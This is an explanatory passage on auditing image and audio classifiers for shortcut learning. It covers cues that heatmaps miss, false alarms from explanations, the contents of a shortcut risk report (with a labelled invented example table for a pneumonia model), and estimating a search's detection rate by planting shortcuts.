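An inspector may be unable to see some cues, no matter how many images she examines. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can be shortcuts for COVID-19. Neither has a particular location for a heatmap to mark. Similarly, the text patterns in UNMASK cannot express topic or style.

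People may be able to test for a suspected cue even when they can't see it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use a method called OSCAR to test whether a medical model relies on a patient's sex. They train one model to recognise sex and another, the balanced model, to make the diagnosis from data in which the disease is equally common in men and women. Software then ranks image regions by how much they matter to each of these models and to the model being tested. If the tested model's ranking is more similar to the sex classifier's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut. The result is a correlation, and someone must first suspect that sex is the cue.

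### The cost of a false alarm

False alarms can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the inspector rejects the pneumonia model because of the tag, but the new hospital uses tags exactly as the training hospitals did. The shortcut would have added 0.9 points to accuracy there, so the replacement might be worse. She might still prefer a model that relies on the lungs because the hospital could change its tags at any time, but she would be judging future risk, since the shortcut would cause no loss at present.

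Other false alarms come from the explanation itself. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a tag that the model does not use. In the audio experiment, a classifier trained on applause without laughter produced the concepts "beep" and "explosion". The "explosion" was probably dense applause that the audio models had misidentified, and the "beep" may have been a cut-off scrap of music. An auditor who took either word literally would look for a sound that wasn't there. Testing the model on inputs with the suspected cue edited and listening to the original clips would both be a small burden compared with rejecting a good classifier.

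### What a risk report should state

"We found no shortcuts" is hard to use without a description of the search. The report should first identify the model version. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that explanations made for a fraud-detection model were consistently less faithful to its retrained replacement, even though the link between the features and fraud had not changed. The old explanations were still partly relevant, so a reader might easily miss that they were out of date.

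The other entries follow from the calculations and errors above. The table gives invented entries for the pneumonia model at the hospital with more tags.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and data searched | Version 3, 5,000 X-rays from the two training hospitals |
| How people saw the evidence | Rules for patterns on at least 2% of images, plus 20 random heatmaps |
| What the search could not detect | Rarer patterns, contrast, sharpness, the patient's sex |
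| Who judged the patterns | Two radiologists, who had no warning about tags |
| Suspicious patterns | Metal tag, on 20% of images |
| Measured reliance | Pasting the tag flipped 90% of "healthy" predictions |
| Conditions at the new hospital | Tags on 60% of images, half of 100 tagged patients had pneumonia |
| Estimated accuracy | 68.4% overall, 54% on tagged images |
| Assumptions | Model reads lungs equally well there, no other shortcut fails |
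| Detection rate of the search | Found 6 of 10 planted shortcuts, raised 2 false alarms on 10 clean models |

The detection rate is the figure an inspector is most likely to lack. She can estimate it by training some copies of the model with known shortcuts and some without, then having colleagues who don't know which is which repeat the search. The planted cues should vary in how common and obvious they are, because a search that finds every bright metal tag may still miss most chest drains.
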